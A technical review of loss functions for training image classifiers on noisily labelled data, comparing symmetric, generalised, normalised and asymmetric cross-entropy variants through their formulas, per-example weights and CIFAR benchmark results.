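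Wang, Zhou and colleagues also modified cross-entropy to −log(p + a), which limits the ratio to (1 + a)/a. On CIFAR-10, this loss reached 87.3% accuracy at 40% uniform noise and 63.8% at 80%, compared with 58.5% and 19.0% for plain cross-entropy. Part of the gain comes from tuning, since Lemire Paquin and colleagues got 69.7% and 32.6% from cross-entropy on the same type of network after adjusting the penalty on large weights.

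The variation ratio measures only the slope in p, without the softmax factor, so it exaggerates the difference between losses at low p. Cross-entropy's slope grows without bound as p approaches 0, but its example weight never exceeds 1. A loss can have an infinite ratio and still give little weight to mislabelled examples, as some mixtures of cross-entropy and MAE do.

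## Symmetric cross-entropy

Models learn quickly with cross-entropy, but it gives mislabelled examples nearly their full weight. MAE gives these examples little weight, but models learn slowly with it. In 2019, Wang and colleagues proposed symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), which combines cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy (RCE), a term that swaps the roles of the label and the prediction. This amounts to adding cross-entropy and MAE together, although they derived it in a different way.

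### The reverse term is MAE

Cross-entropy treats the label as the truth and measures how far the prediction departs from it. When some labels are wrong, Wang and colleagues argue, the prediction may be closer to the truth than the label is, so the loss should also measure the mismatch in the other direction:

cross-entropy = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

reverse cross-entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log yₖ

As before, yₖ is the label's entry for class k. The reverse formula needs the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity, so Wang and colleagues replace log 0 with a negative constant A. They set A to −4 in their main comparisons. The labelled class then contributes nothing, because log 1 is 0, and every other class contributes −A · pₖ. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p, which gives

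RCE = −A(1 − p)

MAE is 2(1 − p), so RCE is MAE multiplied by |A|/2, and the two are identical at A = −2, as Wang and colleagues point out. For the cat photograph with probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, RCE at A = −4 is 1.18 under the label "cat", 2.96 under "dog" and 3.86 under "truck". These add up to 8, as they would for any other prediction over three classes. RCE is therefore a symmetric loss, with the same guarantee under uniform noise as MAE.

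The information-theoretic motivation does little to justify SCE. Wang and colleagues started from the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds the divergences between two distributions in both directions. The reverse divergence also includes the entropy of the prediction, which changes during training, but SCE omits it. With the true value of log 0, the reverse term would be infinite unless the prediction put all its probability on the labelled class. SCE replaces log 0 with the finite constant A, which keeps the term bounded.

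The whole loss is a weighted sum:

SCE = α · cross-entropy + β · RCE = −α log p + β|A|(1 − p)

Symmetric cross-entropy has three hyperparameters (settings that the researcher chooses before training), α, β and A, but β and A only appear as a product. Multiplying both α and β|A| by the same number scales the loss without changing its shape. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* therefore describes the shape with a single number q, the (1 − p) term's share of the total weight. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues chose α = 0.1, β = 1 and A = −4, which makes q about 98%.

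### How SCE weights examples

The cross-entropy term contributes α(1 − p) to the example weight. The slope of the reverse term in p has size β|A|, and multiplying it by the softmax factor p(1 − p) gives β|A|p(1 − p). The sum is

example weight = (1 − p)(α + β|A|p)

The table uses the CIFAR-10 settings.

| p | Cross-entropy weight | SCE weight | SCE relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.3 times |
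| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 3.7 times |

Wang and colleagues explain the effect on hard classes differently, but the formula does not support their account. They say that examples from easy classes soon pass p = 0.5 while those from hard classes stay below it, and that SCE balances the two by speeding up learning below 0.5 and slowing it down above. SCE multiplies the cross-entropy weight by α + β|A|p, which rises steadily with p. In the CIFAR-10 settings the multiplier passes 1 at p = 0.225, so SCE slows learning on the examples that the network recognises worst and speeds it up on all the others, most of all on those it already recognises well. Wang and colleagues derived their gradients for α = β = 1, where the multiplier with A = −4 is 1 + 4p, so SCE does not slow learning on any example.

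The claim probably comes from the shape of the added term. The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.5, so the extra push grows as p rises to 0.5 and then shrinks. But it is equally large at 0.1 and 0.9, so it does not favour examples below 0.5. Their gradient analysis is sounder on another point. The extra push disappears as p approaches 0, where they say the label is probably wrong.

That suggests hard classes gain for a different reason. In the earlier example of 1,000 frogs and 1,000 cats with 40% wrong labels, the clean frogs had reached p = 0.95 and the clean cats 0.5. We now also assume p = 0.02 for the wrong labels.

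| | Clean examples: total push | Mislabelled examples: total push |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs, cross-entropy | 30 | 392 |
| Frogs, SCE | 117 | 71 |
| Cats, cross-entropy | 300 | 392 |
| Cats, SCE | 630 | 71 |

Under cross-entropy, the correctly labelled cats have less total weight than the mislabelled ones, but under SCE they have about nine times as much. Half-learned examples gain the most weight in absolute terms, and a hard class has many of them. These figures are illustrative and based on assumed probabilities. A disadvantage is that a correctly labelled cat that the network firmly takes for a dog, with p = 0.05, gets less than a third of the weight it would get under cross-entropy.

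The small cross-entropy term matters mostly at very low p. Below p = 0.025 it supplies more than half of the weight, and as p approaches 0 the weight approaches α = 0.1, whereas under MAE it approaches 0. Poorly recognised examples therefore still contribute to training, but so do wrong labels, which the model can slowly memorise. In the worked example with 600 clean and 400 mislabelled examples, the total weight of the mislabelled examples overtakes that of the clean ones when the clean examples pass p = 0.97, compared with 0.35 under cross-entropy.

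In Ou and Zhang's measurements during training on CIFAR-10, SCE fell between cross-entropy and MAE. At 40% uniform noise, the average weight of a clean example was 1.27 times that of a mislabelled one, and the noise lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. With human labelling errors, the ratio was 0.86 and the noise lowered accuracy by 15.8 points. Ou and Zhang picked the hyperparameters to show a range of weighting curves, so a tuned SCE might do better.

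### Classes, confidence and ablation

Wang and colleagues used SCE, this time with A = −6, to retrain the eight-layer network from their class-by-class experiment. At 40% uniform noise, final accuracy ranged from 75% for the worst class to 95% for the best, whereas cross-entropy had left cats at about 60%. The same network seems to have reached at most about 80% on cats with clean labels, so SCE recovered most of the accuracy that the hardest class had lost to noise. SCE also raised accuracy in every class at 60% noise.

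The true-positive counts are better evidence that the network did not memorise the noisy labels. Every class had more than 4,000 true positives of a possible 5,000, and automobile, frog, horse, ship and truck had close to 5,000. At 40% noise only about 3,000 training images per class keep the right label, so the network must have assigned at least 1,000 of each class's roughly 2,000 mislabelled images to their true class, and nearly all of them in the easiest classes.

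The rise in average confidence on correctly labelled cats to 0.95 is weaker evidence, partly because the loss itself produces high confidence. If a network gives a group of similar images the same prediction, and a share sₖ of them has label k, the average SCE is lowest at

pₖ = α sₖ / (λ − β|A| sₖ)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take cats that resemble dogs, whose noisy labels are 43% "cat" and 21% "dog" at 40% noise. Cross-entropy is lowest at a probability of 0.43 for "cat". SCE, with the settings of the class experiment, is lowest at 0.97. A confidence of 0.95 is thus about what the loss demands wherever "cat" is the most common label, even for ambiguous images.

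Wang and colleagues also removed or enlarged each term in turn, on CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform noise:

- Cross-entropy alone overfitted, and multiplying it by a larger constant did not help or made the overfitting worse.
- RCE alone did not overfit, even when they enlarged it, but it learned slowly.
- The two together did far better than either.

Varying α had the effect the weight formula predicts. Values of 0.5 and 1 led to more overfitting, and 0.01 made learning slow. Changing A between −2 and −8 made little difference at α = 0.1 but mattered somewhat more at α = 1. The share q helps explain this because, over that range, it rises only from 95% to 99% at α = 0.1 but from 67% to 89% at α = 1.

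Adding the reverse term also improved Forward, a method that corrects the predictions with the noise transition matrix. Forward was given the true matrix, which a practitioner would not normally have. At 60% uniform noise, the reverse term raised Forward's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.6% to 79.6%, about the same as SCE reached without any knowledge of the noise. So Forward still benefited from a term that resists memorisation, even though it already corrected for the noise on average.

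### The original benchmark results

In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, SCE reached 80.07% accuracy at 60% uniform noise, averaged over five runs. Cross-entropy reached 66.62%, and generalised cross-entropy (GCE), a loss by Zhang and Sabuncu that lies between cross-entropy and MAE, reached 75.20%. At 80% noise, SCE reached 53.8%, against 34.8% for cross-entropy. With clean labels SCE matched cross-entropy at 89.3%, so its robustness did not reduce clean-label accuracy on this ten-class dataset.

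On Clothing1M, whose label errors come from sellers' descriptions, the gain was much smaller. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for ten epochs and got 71.02% accuracy with SCE, 68.80% with cross-entropy and 69.75% with GCE. The 2.2-point gap between SCE and cross-entropy is larger than sampling error on 10,526 test images would usually produce, but they report only one figure per method and no spread between runs.

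The CIFAR-100 results looked strong too. At 60% uniform noise SCE reached 41.47% and cross-entropy 25.39%.

### The reruns

A year later, *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Huang et al., 2020), which shares three authors with the original SCE paper, tested SCE again as a baseline for a new family of losses. On CIFAR-100 at 60% noise, SCE now reached 22.35% accuracy and cross-entropy 22.15%. The gain was absent at the other noise rates too, with SCE 1.6 points behind cross-entropy at 20% noise, 1.4 behind at 40% and level at 80%.

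*On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) ran the comparison a third time, with an 18-layer residual network, and found a clear gain on both datasets. It reports each method's best accuracy. If that means the peak during training, the results leave out much of the accuracy that cross-entropy loses to late memorisation. The table gives accuracy at 60% uniform noise.

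| Dataset | Experiment | Cross-entropy | GCE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues | 66.62% | 75.20% | 80.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and colleagues | 40.90% | 72.00% | 66.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels* | 76.26% | 85.76% | 84.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 25.39% | 36.16% | 41.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ma and colleagues | 22.15% | 45.18% | 22.35% |
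| CIFAR-100 | *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels* | 43.20% | 53.86% | 54.17% |

On CIFAR-10, SCE beat cross-entropy by 8 to 25 points in all three experiments, but GCE beat SCE in both reruns. Accuracy also varies widely between experiments with the same loss. On an eight-layer network, SCE's accuracy was 14 points lower in 2020 than in 2019, with the same α, β and A but a different learning rate, learning-rate schedule and penalty on large weights.

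### What explains the CIFAR-100 gain

For CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues used α = 6, β = 0.1 and A = −4, because a larger cross-entropy term helps the network converge on a difficult dataset. With these numbers the example weight is

(1 − p)(6 + 0.4p)

The second factor varies only between 6 and 6.4, so the loss is about six times cross-entropy, and the relative weight of any two examples changes by at most 7%. The reverse term's share q is 6%, compared with 98% on CIFAR-10. Such a small change in weighting is unlikely to raise accuracy from 25% to 41%.

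However, the factor of six may well do so. All the networks trained with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. With the training algorithm Wang and colleagues used, multiplying the loss by six has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by six and dividing the weight decay by six. Their SCE run on CIFAR-100 was therefore close to a cross-entropy run with a learning rate of 0.6 and a weight decay of about 0.0008, while the cross-entropy baseline used 0.1 and 0.005.

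Several results suggest that a weight decay of 0.005 was too strong at heavy noise. *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), by some of the same researchers, trained the same 44-layer network on CIFAR-100 with a weight decay of 0.0001 and for 200 epochs instead of 150. Cross-entropy reached 68.2% on clean labels and 30.1% at 60% noise, about four and five points higher than in the 2019 paper. At 20% and 40% noise it did worse than in 2019, by 6 and 8 points, as one would expect if strong decay holds back memorisation at moderate noise but prevents learning when few labels are right. The 2018 paper's method, which gradually replaces the given labels with the network's own predictions, reached 42.3% at 60% noise in the 2018 setting, slightly above SCE's 41.5%, and 35.3% in the 2019 setting.

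SCE beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 even with clean labels, 66.8% against 64.3%. Since there is no noise to resist, a better match between the size of the loss and the weight decay is a more natural explanation than robustness to noise. At 80% noise, training was close to failing altogether. Bootstrap, a baseline that mixes the given labels with the network's predictions, fell to 1.00%, the same as guessing among 100 classes.

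The explanation also fits the 2020 rerun. Ma and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.00001 on CIFAR-100, so dividing it by six would change little. They report that the best settings for the baselines matched those in the original papers, but they list SCE's values only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Enlarged cross-entropy did not help in the ablation on CIFAR-10, however. But that experiment used a weight decay of 0.0001, fifty times smaller than in the main comparison, so there was little excess decay for the larger loss to offset. Ou and Zhang have shown separately that simply raising or lowering a fixed learning rate made cross-entropy robust to uniform noise on MNIST. The direct test would be to train with cross-entropy multiplied by six on CIFAR-100 in the 2019 setting, but Wang and colleagues do not report this. Without that test, the training setting is the most likely explanation, but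 it is not established.

The 2022 gain on CIFAR-100 needs a different explanation, because SCE was slightly worse than cross-entropy on clean labels (72.4% against 73.2%) but 11 points better at 60% noise. That pattern looks like real robustness. A larger share of the reverse term would produce it, so the CIFAR-100 evidence as a whole reflects particular settings more than the loss itself.

### Partly noise-tolerant

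The cross-entropy term keeps SCE from being a symmetric loss, and how much this matters depends on q. Suppose a network must give the same prediction for 1,000 unmistakable frogs whose labels have 40% uniform noise. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of "frog" is 0.60 under cross-entropy, 0.98 under SCE with the CIFAR-10 settings and 1 under MAE. With 100 classes, 60% noise and the CIFAR-100 settings, the best probability is 0.41 under SCE and 0.40 under cross-entropy. SCE is therefore nearly noise-tolerant in the first case and hardly tolerant in the second.

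SCE, like MAE, also has a weakness under class-dependent noise. If the network gives a cat labelled "dog" a probability of 0.3 for "dog", SCE with the CIFAR-10 settings assigns that example a weight of 0.91, compared with 0.70 under cross-entropy, and so pushes the network harder towards the wrong label. With the standard flips on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 40%, the gain over cross-entropy was 2.1 points in the original paper, where Wang and colleagues raised β to 5 for this case, 3.2 points in the 2020 rerun, and 0.4 points in the 2022 experiment. At rates of 20% and 30%, the gain in the rerun was only 0.3 points.

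Ghiassi, Birke and Chen (2023) estimate the noise transition matrix from a small set of trusted clean labels, then use it to correct the cross-entropy term and to set the weights of the two terms. Their method specifically targets hard classes but, unlike SCE, requires clean labels. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks and Model Scales* (2024) adapts the combination of a fast term and a robust term to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, because estimates of each action's value are noisy.

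For ten classes and uniform noise, SCE corrects most of the under-learning that Wang and colleagues found in the hard classes, and it delays memorisation in all classes. It does so by behaving almost like MAE, with just enough cross-entropy to start learning. On 100 classes, Wang and colleagues had to give cross-entropy more weight than the MAE-like term to make the network converge, and this removed most of the protection against noisy labels.

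## Bounded losses between cross-entropy and mean absolute error

Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds cross-entropy and MAE. A year earlier, Zhang and Sabuncu had proposed a single formula that interpolates between the two. Their loss has a finite maximum, which limits how much a wrong label can add to it. Cross-entropy is unbounded, and so is SCE because it includes cross-entropy as a term.

### Generalised cross-entropy

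The formula for generalised cross-entropy (GCE) is

GCE = (1 − p^q)/q

where p is the labelled-class probability and q is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. At q = 1 the formula becomes 1 − p, which is half of MAE. When q is close to 0, p^q is close to 1 + q log p, so the fraction approaches −log p, which is cross-entropy. The maximum is 1/q, at p = 0. Zhang and Sabuncu mostly used q = 0.7, which caps the loss at 1.43. A label with a probability of 0.001 costs 1.42 under this loss and 6.9 under cross-entropy.

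The slope of GCE in p has size p^(q−1). Multiplying it by the softmax factor p(1 − p) gives

example weight = p^q · (1 − p)

This is cross-entropy's weight multiplied by p^q.

| p | Cross-entropy weight | GCE weight, q = 0.7 | GCE weight, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

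The three columns are nearly equal for examples the network already fits and differ where p is low. In the worked example with 600 clean examples at p = 0.9 and 400 mislabelled ones at p = 0.02, GCE with q = 0.7 gives the clean examples a total push of 56 and the mislabelled ones 25. The ratio of clean to mislabelled push is therefore about 2 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 under MAE and 1 to 6.5 under cross-entropy.

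In the earlier comparison of frogs and cats, suppose the clean cats are at p = 0.5 and the wrong labels at p = 0.02. Under GCE, the clean cats have a total push of 185 against 25 for the mislabelled ones, so the network can keep learning cats. The clean frogs, at p = 0.95, have only 29 against 25, so wrong labels push nearly as hard as right ones. GCE therefore protects a class the network is still learning much better than one it has already learned. But GCE also reduces the weight of a correctly labelled cat that the network takes for a dog. At p = 0.05, that cat's weight is 0.12, an eighth of its weight under cross-entropy.

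Zhang and Sabuncu trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with several values of q. Raising q slowed training and lowered accuracy when the labels were clean. With noisy labels, it delayed memorisation and raised accuracy, but only up to some value of q. With q = 0.7, they saw no overfitting at noise rates up to 50%.

That protection depends on the training set-up. In another experiment, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a shallow network for 100 epochs with 40% uniform label noise and no data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips). GCE's final accuracy was 64.8%, barely above cross-entropy's 62.4%, while MAE reached 74.3%. They attribute GCE's poor result to overfitting that began long before the last epoch.

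### How close GCE comes to being symmetric

GCE is not a symmetric loss unless q = 1, but its total over all K labels can vary only between two limits:

(K − K^(1−q))/q ≤ total over the labels ≤ (K − 1)/q

The generalized cross-entropy loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the predicted probability of the label and q is between 0 and 1. Its sum over all possible labels is lowest when the prediction gives every class the same probability and highest when it gives one class a probability of 1. For ten classes and q = 0.7, these limits are 11.4 and 12.9. For q = 1, they are equal.

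Zhang and Sabuncu use the gap between the limits to bound the damage from uniform noise. The best classifier on noisy data has a clean risk that exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

η · (K^(1−q) − 1) / (q · (K − 1 − ηK))

With ten classes and q = 0.7, the bound is 0.11 at 40% noise and 1.14 at 80%. These numbers can be converted to error rates if some classifier has a clean risk of zero. A misclassified image has a predicted probability of at most 0.5 for its true class, so its loss is at least 0.55. The bound therefore allows an error rate of up to 21% at 40% noise and any error rate at 80%. Like the guarantee for symmetric losses, it does not rule out memorisation of a finite training set.

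### Dropping the examples the network doubts

Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a truncated version, which is constant for any example whose p falls below a threshold k:

truncated GCE = (1 − k^q)/q if p ≤ k, and (1 − p^q)/q if p > k

The loss is constant below the threshold, so an example there has a weight of exactly zero. The experiments use k = 0.5. For ten classes, the total over the labels then lies between 4.9 and 5.5, and the calculation above gives an upper bound of 8% errors at 40% noise, instead of 21%. At 80% noise, the bound is still 80%.

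A network cannot start training with this loss. With ten classes, an untrained network gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so every example is below the threshold and none has any influence. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore trained with ordinary GCE on all examples for the first 40 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the first 80 of 150 on CIFAR-100. After that, they computed p for the whole training set every ten epochs, using the network from the epoch with the best accuracy on a held-out tenth of the noisy data. They trained only on examples with p of at least 0.5, so a dropped example could return if its p rose to that level.

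The threshold keeps or drops each example based on the network's predictions at the end of the warm-up. If the network already recognises a cat, the wrong label "dog" has a low probability and the example is dropped. If it mistakes the cat for a dog, an example correctly labelled "cat" is dropped and one wrongly labelled "dog" is kept. Hard classes contain more of these misclassified images. Zhang and Sabuncu do not count the dropped examples by class, but other methods that select low-loss examples favoured some classes over others.

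### Results, and the case where GCE loses to cross-entropy

The main comparison used the 34-layer network, averaged over five runs.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | MAE | GCE | Truncated GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 81.88% | 67.00% | 87.13% | 87.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 53.82% | 38.63% | 64.07% | 67.92% |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent, rate 20% | 88.59% | 52.93% | 89.33% | 89.45% |
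| CIFAR-10, class-dependent, rate 40% | 80.11% | 45.52% | 76.74% | 82.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 37.41% | 7.74% | 53.16% | 54.04% |

Each figure comes from the epoch with the best accuracy on the held-out noisy data, so the comparison leaves out most of the accuracy that cross-entropy loses to late memorisation. GCE still beat cross-entropy by 5 to 16 points under uniform noise. On CIFAR-100 at 60% noise, it also beat the Forward correction method, even when Forward used the true noise transition matrix (53.2% against 44.6%).

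With 40% class-dependent noise, GCE did worse than cross-entropy by 3.4 points. This case matters most for hard classes because the standard flips affect five classes, four of which were hard in the 2019 experiment. If the whole difference fell on those five classes, they lost an average of nearly 7 points each. GCE also had no advantage in later experiments with an eight-layer network. Ma and colleagues measured 74.98% for GCE and 75.00% for cross-entropy, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured 69.12% and 73.70%.

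Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network gives high confidence to wrong labels that name a similar class. This could hurt training under GCE, which gives less weight to labels to which the network assigns low probability. Suppose that, of 100 similar cats, 60 are labelled "cat" and 40 "dog", and that the network has drifted to a probability of 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for dog. Under cross-entropy, the correct labels push towards "cat" with a total of 42 and the wrong ones push towards "dog" with 12, so the network corrects itself quickly. Under GCE the totals are 18 and 9, so the correct labels still push harder, but by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.5.

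Truncation raised accuracy by 5.5 points over ordinary GCE, so the network's predictions after the warm-up were good enough to remove more wrong labels than right ones. Truncated GCE beat cross-entropy by only 2.2 points, and the standard deviation of cross-entropy's accuracy across runs was 1.4 points.

Truncation helped far more with the shallow network, where truncated GCE reached 79.1% against 64.8% for ordinary GCE. In the same set-up with open-set noise, where 40% of the training images came from CIFAR-100 and carried random CIFAR-10 labels, cross-entropy reached 62.9%, GCE 71.1% and truncated GCE 79.6%. No CIFAR-10 label would be right for such an image, so removing it is probably the best a loss can do.

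### Making any loss symmetric by division

GCE approaches symmetry without reaching it. Ma and colleagues showed in 2020 that a simple division turns any non-negative loss into a symmetric one:

normalised loss = L(y) / [L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K)]

The loss values over all labels now add up to 1 for every prediction. For MAE the denominator is already constant, so normalising only rescales the loss. Normalising cross-entropy gives a new loss, normalised cross-entropy (NCE), which is −log p divided by the sum of −log pₖ over all classes.

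NCE has the usual guarantee under uniform noise. For class-dependent noise, Ma and colleagues also require that the loss for any single label be at most 1/(K − 1). NCE does not meet this condition, although they consider it easy to satisfy. With ten classes the limit is 0.11, but a prediction that gives the label a probability of 0.0001 and divides the rest evenly among the other classes has a loss of 0.32.

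The larger problem is that NCE learns poorly. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with clean labels, NCE reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 30.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.5% and 70.9% for cross-entropy.

Ma and colleagues blame the denominator, which can grow while p stays where it is. Suppose that a network with ten classes gives every class a probability of 0.1. The loss is 2.30 divided by 23.0, or 0.100. Now suppose that it moves to 0.892 for one wrong class and 0.001 for each of the other eight, leaving the labelled class at 0.1. The numerator is unchanged, but the denominator rises to 57.7 and the loss falls to 0.040. The loss has dropped by 60%, and the network has learned to predict the wrong class with confidence. (Ma and colleagues state that the denominator is largest when the other classes share the remaining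 probability equally. It is smallest there, because −log pₖ rises ever more steeply as a probability approaches zero, but their point that the loss can fall without learning holds.)

The division also shrinks the gradient. At the start of training, NCE's gradient on the labelled class's logit is 23 times smaller than cross-entropy's. For an example at p = 0.9, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes, it is 34 times smaller. Ma and colleagues multiplied NCE by a constant to compensate, but on CIFAR-100 this helped only slightly, late in training.

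### Active and passive losses

Ma and colleagues' remedy was to add a second robust loss. They call a loss active if its formula contains a term only for the labelled class, as −log p does, and passive if it also contains terms for other classes. MAE is passive by this definition because it adds up |pₖ − yₖ| over all classes, and so is reverse cross-entropy (RCE), the second term of SCE. They combine one of each:

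active-passive loss = α · NCE + β · MAE (or RCE)

The sum is symmetric because both parts are. The passive part is meant to keep the probabilities of the other classes low, so that the loss can no longer fall while p stays the same.

The table gives accuracy at 60% uniform noise. *Active Negative Loss* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested MAE alone in a similar set-up, with an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100.

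| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40.90% | 22.15% | Ma and colleagues |
| GCE | 72.00% | 45.18% | Ma and colleagues |
| MAE alone | 76.82% | 3.63% | Ye and colleagues |
| NCE alone | 62.47% | 14.66% | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
| NCE + MAE | 77.61% | 48.06% | Ma and colleagues |
| NCE + RCE | 79.78% | 47.12% | Ma and colleagues |

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from MAE, and adding NCE improves accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. On CIFAR-100, neither loss works alone, but together they reach three times the accuracy of the better one and come within 3 points of GCE. With clean labels, NCE + RCE is slightly less accurate than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 (69.0% compared with 70.9%).

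Pairing an active loss with a passive one works, but the explanation for it does not hold up. Ou and Zhang object that the split between active and passive depends on how one writes the loss. MAE is passive when written as a sum over all classes and active when written as 2(1 − p), but the two forms are the same function with the same gradients. Ma and colleagues themselves note that MAE splits into an active and a passive part. In the ten-class example, MAE is 1.8 both before and after the network becomes confident in the wrong class, so it does not penalise that change.

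In later experiments too, the successful combinations all include NCE. Ma and colleagues had reported that two active losses together, or two passive ones, still underfit, but their passive pair was MAE + RCE, and RCE is just a multiple of MAE. Wang, Liu and colleagues paired MAE with an active loss other than NCE. On CIFAR-10 with a 40% flip rate, this pair reached 57.8% accuracy, the same as MAE alone, while NCE + RCE reached 77.9%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues combined NCE with −log(p + a), which is also active, and this pair beat all the earlier ones in their tests.

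The gradient of NCE suggests why. Consider a truck labelled "frog", to which the network gives 0.9 for truck, 0.02 for frog and 0.01 for each of the eight other classes. Cross-entropy raises the frog logit and lowers the others by the same total amount, with 92% of the decrease falling on the truck logit. Under NCE, only 15% falls on the truck logit and the rest is spread over the eight other classes, so the wrong label does little to weaken the correct prediction. Examples with p near zero also keep some influence under NCE, whereas they have almost none under MAE. This explanation comes from the formulas, and none of these experiments isolates it.

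### Asymmetric losses

Symmetry is sufficient for noise tolerance but not necessary. Xiong Zhou and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, asymmetry, in 2021, which Wang, Liu and colleagues restate. A loss is asymmetric if, for any label shares in which one label is more common than every other, the prediction that minimises the average loss puts all its probability on that label. Every symmetric loss satisfies this condition, which is unrelated to asymmetric (class-dependent) noise.

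Suppose 60% of a group of similar images are labeled "cat" and 40% are labeled "dog". Average cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.60. The minimum is at 0.70 for the exponential loss e⁻ᵖ and at 0.79 for GCE with q = 0.7. An asymmetric loss must have its minimum at 1 here, and of these four losses only MAE does.

If the correct label is the most common one for every image, an asymmetric loss is noise-tolerant even when the clean risk is not zero. A loss can satisfy the asymmetry condition at some noise rates and not at others, so designers can choose one that is easier to train than MAE. Wang, Zhou and colleagues give a threshold for the variation ratio that makes the condition simple to check.

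The condition concerns the most common noisy label, so it does not help where label flips have made the wrong class the most common, as in the earlier example of birds and airplanes.

### Active negative loss

Ye and colleagues replaced the MAE in the active-passive combination, because they considered it the cause of slow training. Their substitute, normalised negative cross-entropy, is

NNCE = 1 − (A + log p) / Σₖ (A + log pₖ)

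where A is about 16.1, the cross-entropy at a probability of 10⁻⁷, the smallest that they allow. The sum over labels is always K − 1, so the loss is symmetric. Its push on the logit of the labelled class grows as the network learns the example. With ten classes it is 0.0065 at the start of training, 0.0096 at p = 0.9 and 0.0128 at p = 0.98 (if the other classes share the rest evenly), whereas the weights of cross-entropy and MAE both fall to zero as p approaches 1.

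The full active negative loss adds this term to NCE. At 60% uniform noise it reached 81.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51.5% on CIFAR-100, gains of 1.2 and 5.3 points over NCE + RCE. Part of the gain may come from a different weight penalty. With ordinary weight decay the loss overfitted on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, so Ye and colleagues penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values instead, while the other losses kept ordinary weight decay.

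The loss did no better than NCE + RCE with class-dependent noise at a rate of 40%, where both reached about 77.7%. Ye and colleagues plotted how often the network predicted each class and found that it reproduced the imbalance that the flips create, such as too many automobiles and too few trucks. They added a term that is lowest when the average predicted probability is the same for every class:

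log K + Σₖ πₖ log πₖ

where πₖ is the average probability of class k over a batch. This raised accuracy from 77.6% to 81.5%, and from 74.6% to 81.0% under image-dependent noise at 40%. On CIFAR-100 it made little difference. The term assumes that the true classes are equal in size, which holds for the CIFAR datasets. In a dataset with rare classes it would push the network to predict them too often.

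### Joint asymmetric loss

Wang, Liu and colleagues kept NCE and replaced MAE with a variant of squared error, which they call asymmetric mean square error:

AMSE = [(a − p)² + Σ pₖ² over the other classes] / K

At a = 1 this is ordinary squared error divided by K. The loss becomes asymmetric when a is large enough for the noise. With ten classes and uniform noise, a must be at least 1.8 at a noise rate of 40% and 9 at 80%. If 40% of cats are labelled "dog", it must be at least 5. Expanding the square gives (a² − 2ap + Σₖ pₖ²)/K. With a = 30, the value used in the CIFAR-10 tests, this equals a constant plus three times MAE plus a tenth of the sum of squared probabilities. The loss is therefore mostly MAE, with a mild penalty on confident predictions.

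On CIFAR-10, AMSE combined with NCE reached 82.0% accuracy at 60% uniform noise and 65.4% at 80%, compared with 81.3% and 62.3% for active negative loss. With 40% class-dependent noise, the combination reached 79.5%, compared with 78.0% for active negative loss and 73.9% for cross-entropy. AMSE alone reached 58.1%, about the same as MAE. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, where the combination reached 51.7% with 60% image-dependent noise, compared with 48.1% for active negative loss and 24.5% for cross-entropy.

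### Variation-bounded loss

The simplest of the three losses that Wang, Zhou and colleagues built to have a finite variation ratio is the modified cross-entropy −log(p + a), whose example weight is

p(1 − p)/(p + a)

For a = 0 this is cross-entropy's weight. With a = 5, the value used for the CIFAR-10 feature plots, the divisor varies only between 5 and 6, so the weights match those of a scaled-down MAE to within 20%. On CIFAR-10 this loss performs about as well without NCE, reaching 82.28% accuracy alone and 82.33% with NCE at 60% uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, adding NCE raised accuracy from 49.7% to 57.6% at 60% noise but lowered it from 33.0% to 30.2% at 80%.

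The following table compares several designs within their experiment, so that the networks and training schedules match.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | CIFAR-10, class-dependent, rate 40% | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 60% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 39.21% | 73.70% | 71.00% | 23.34% |
| GCE | 76.30% | 69.12% | 64.07% | 46.29% |
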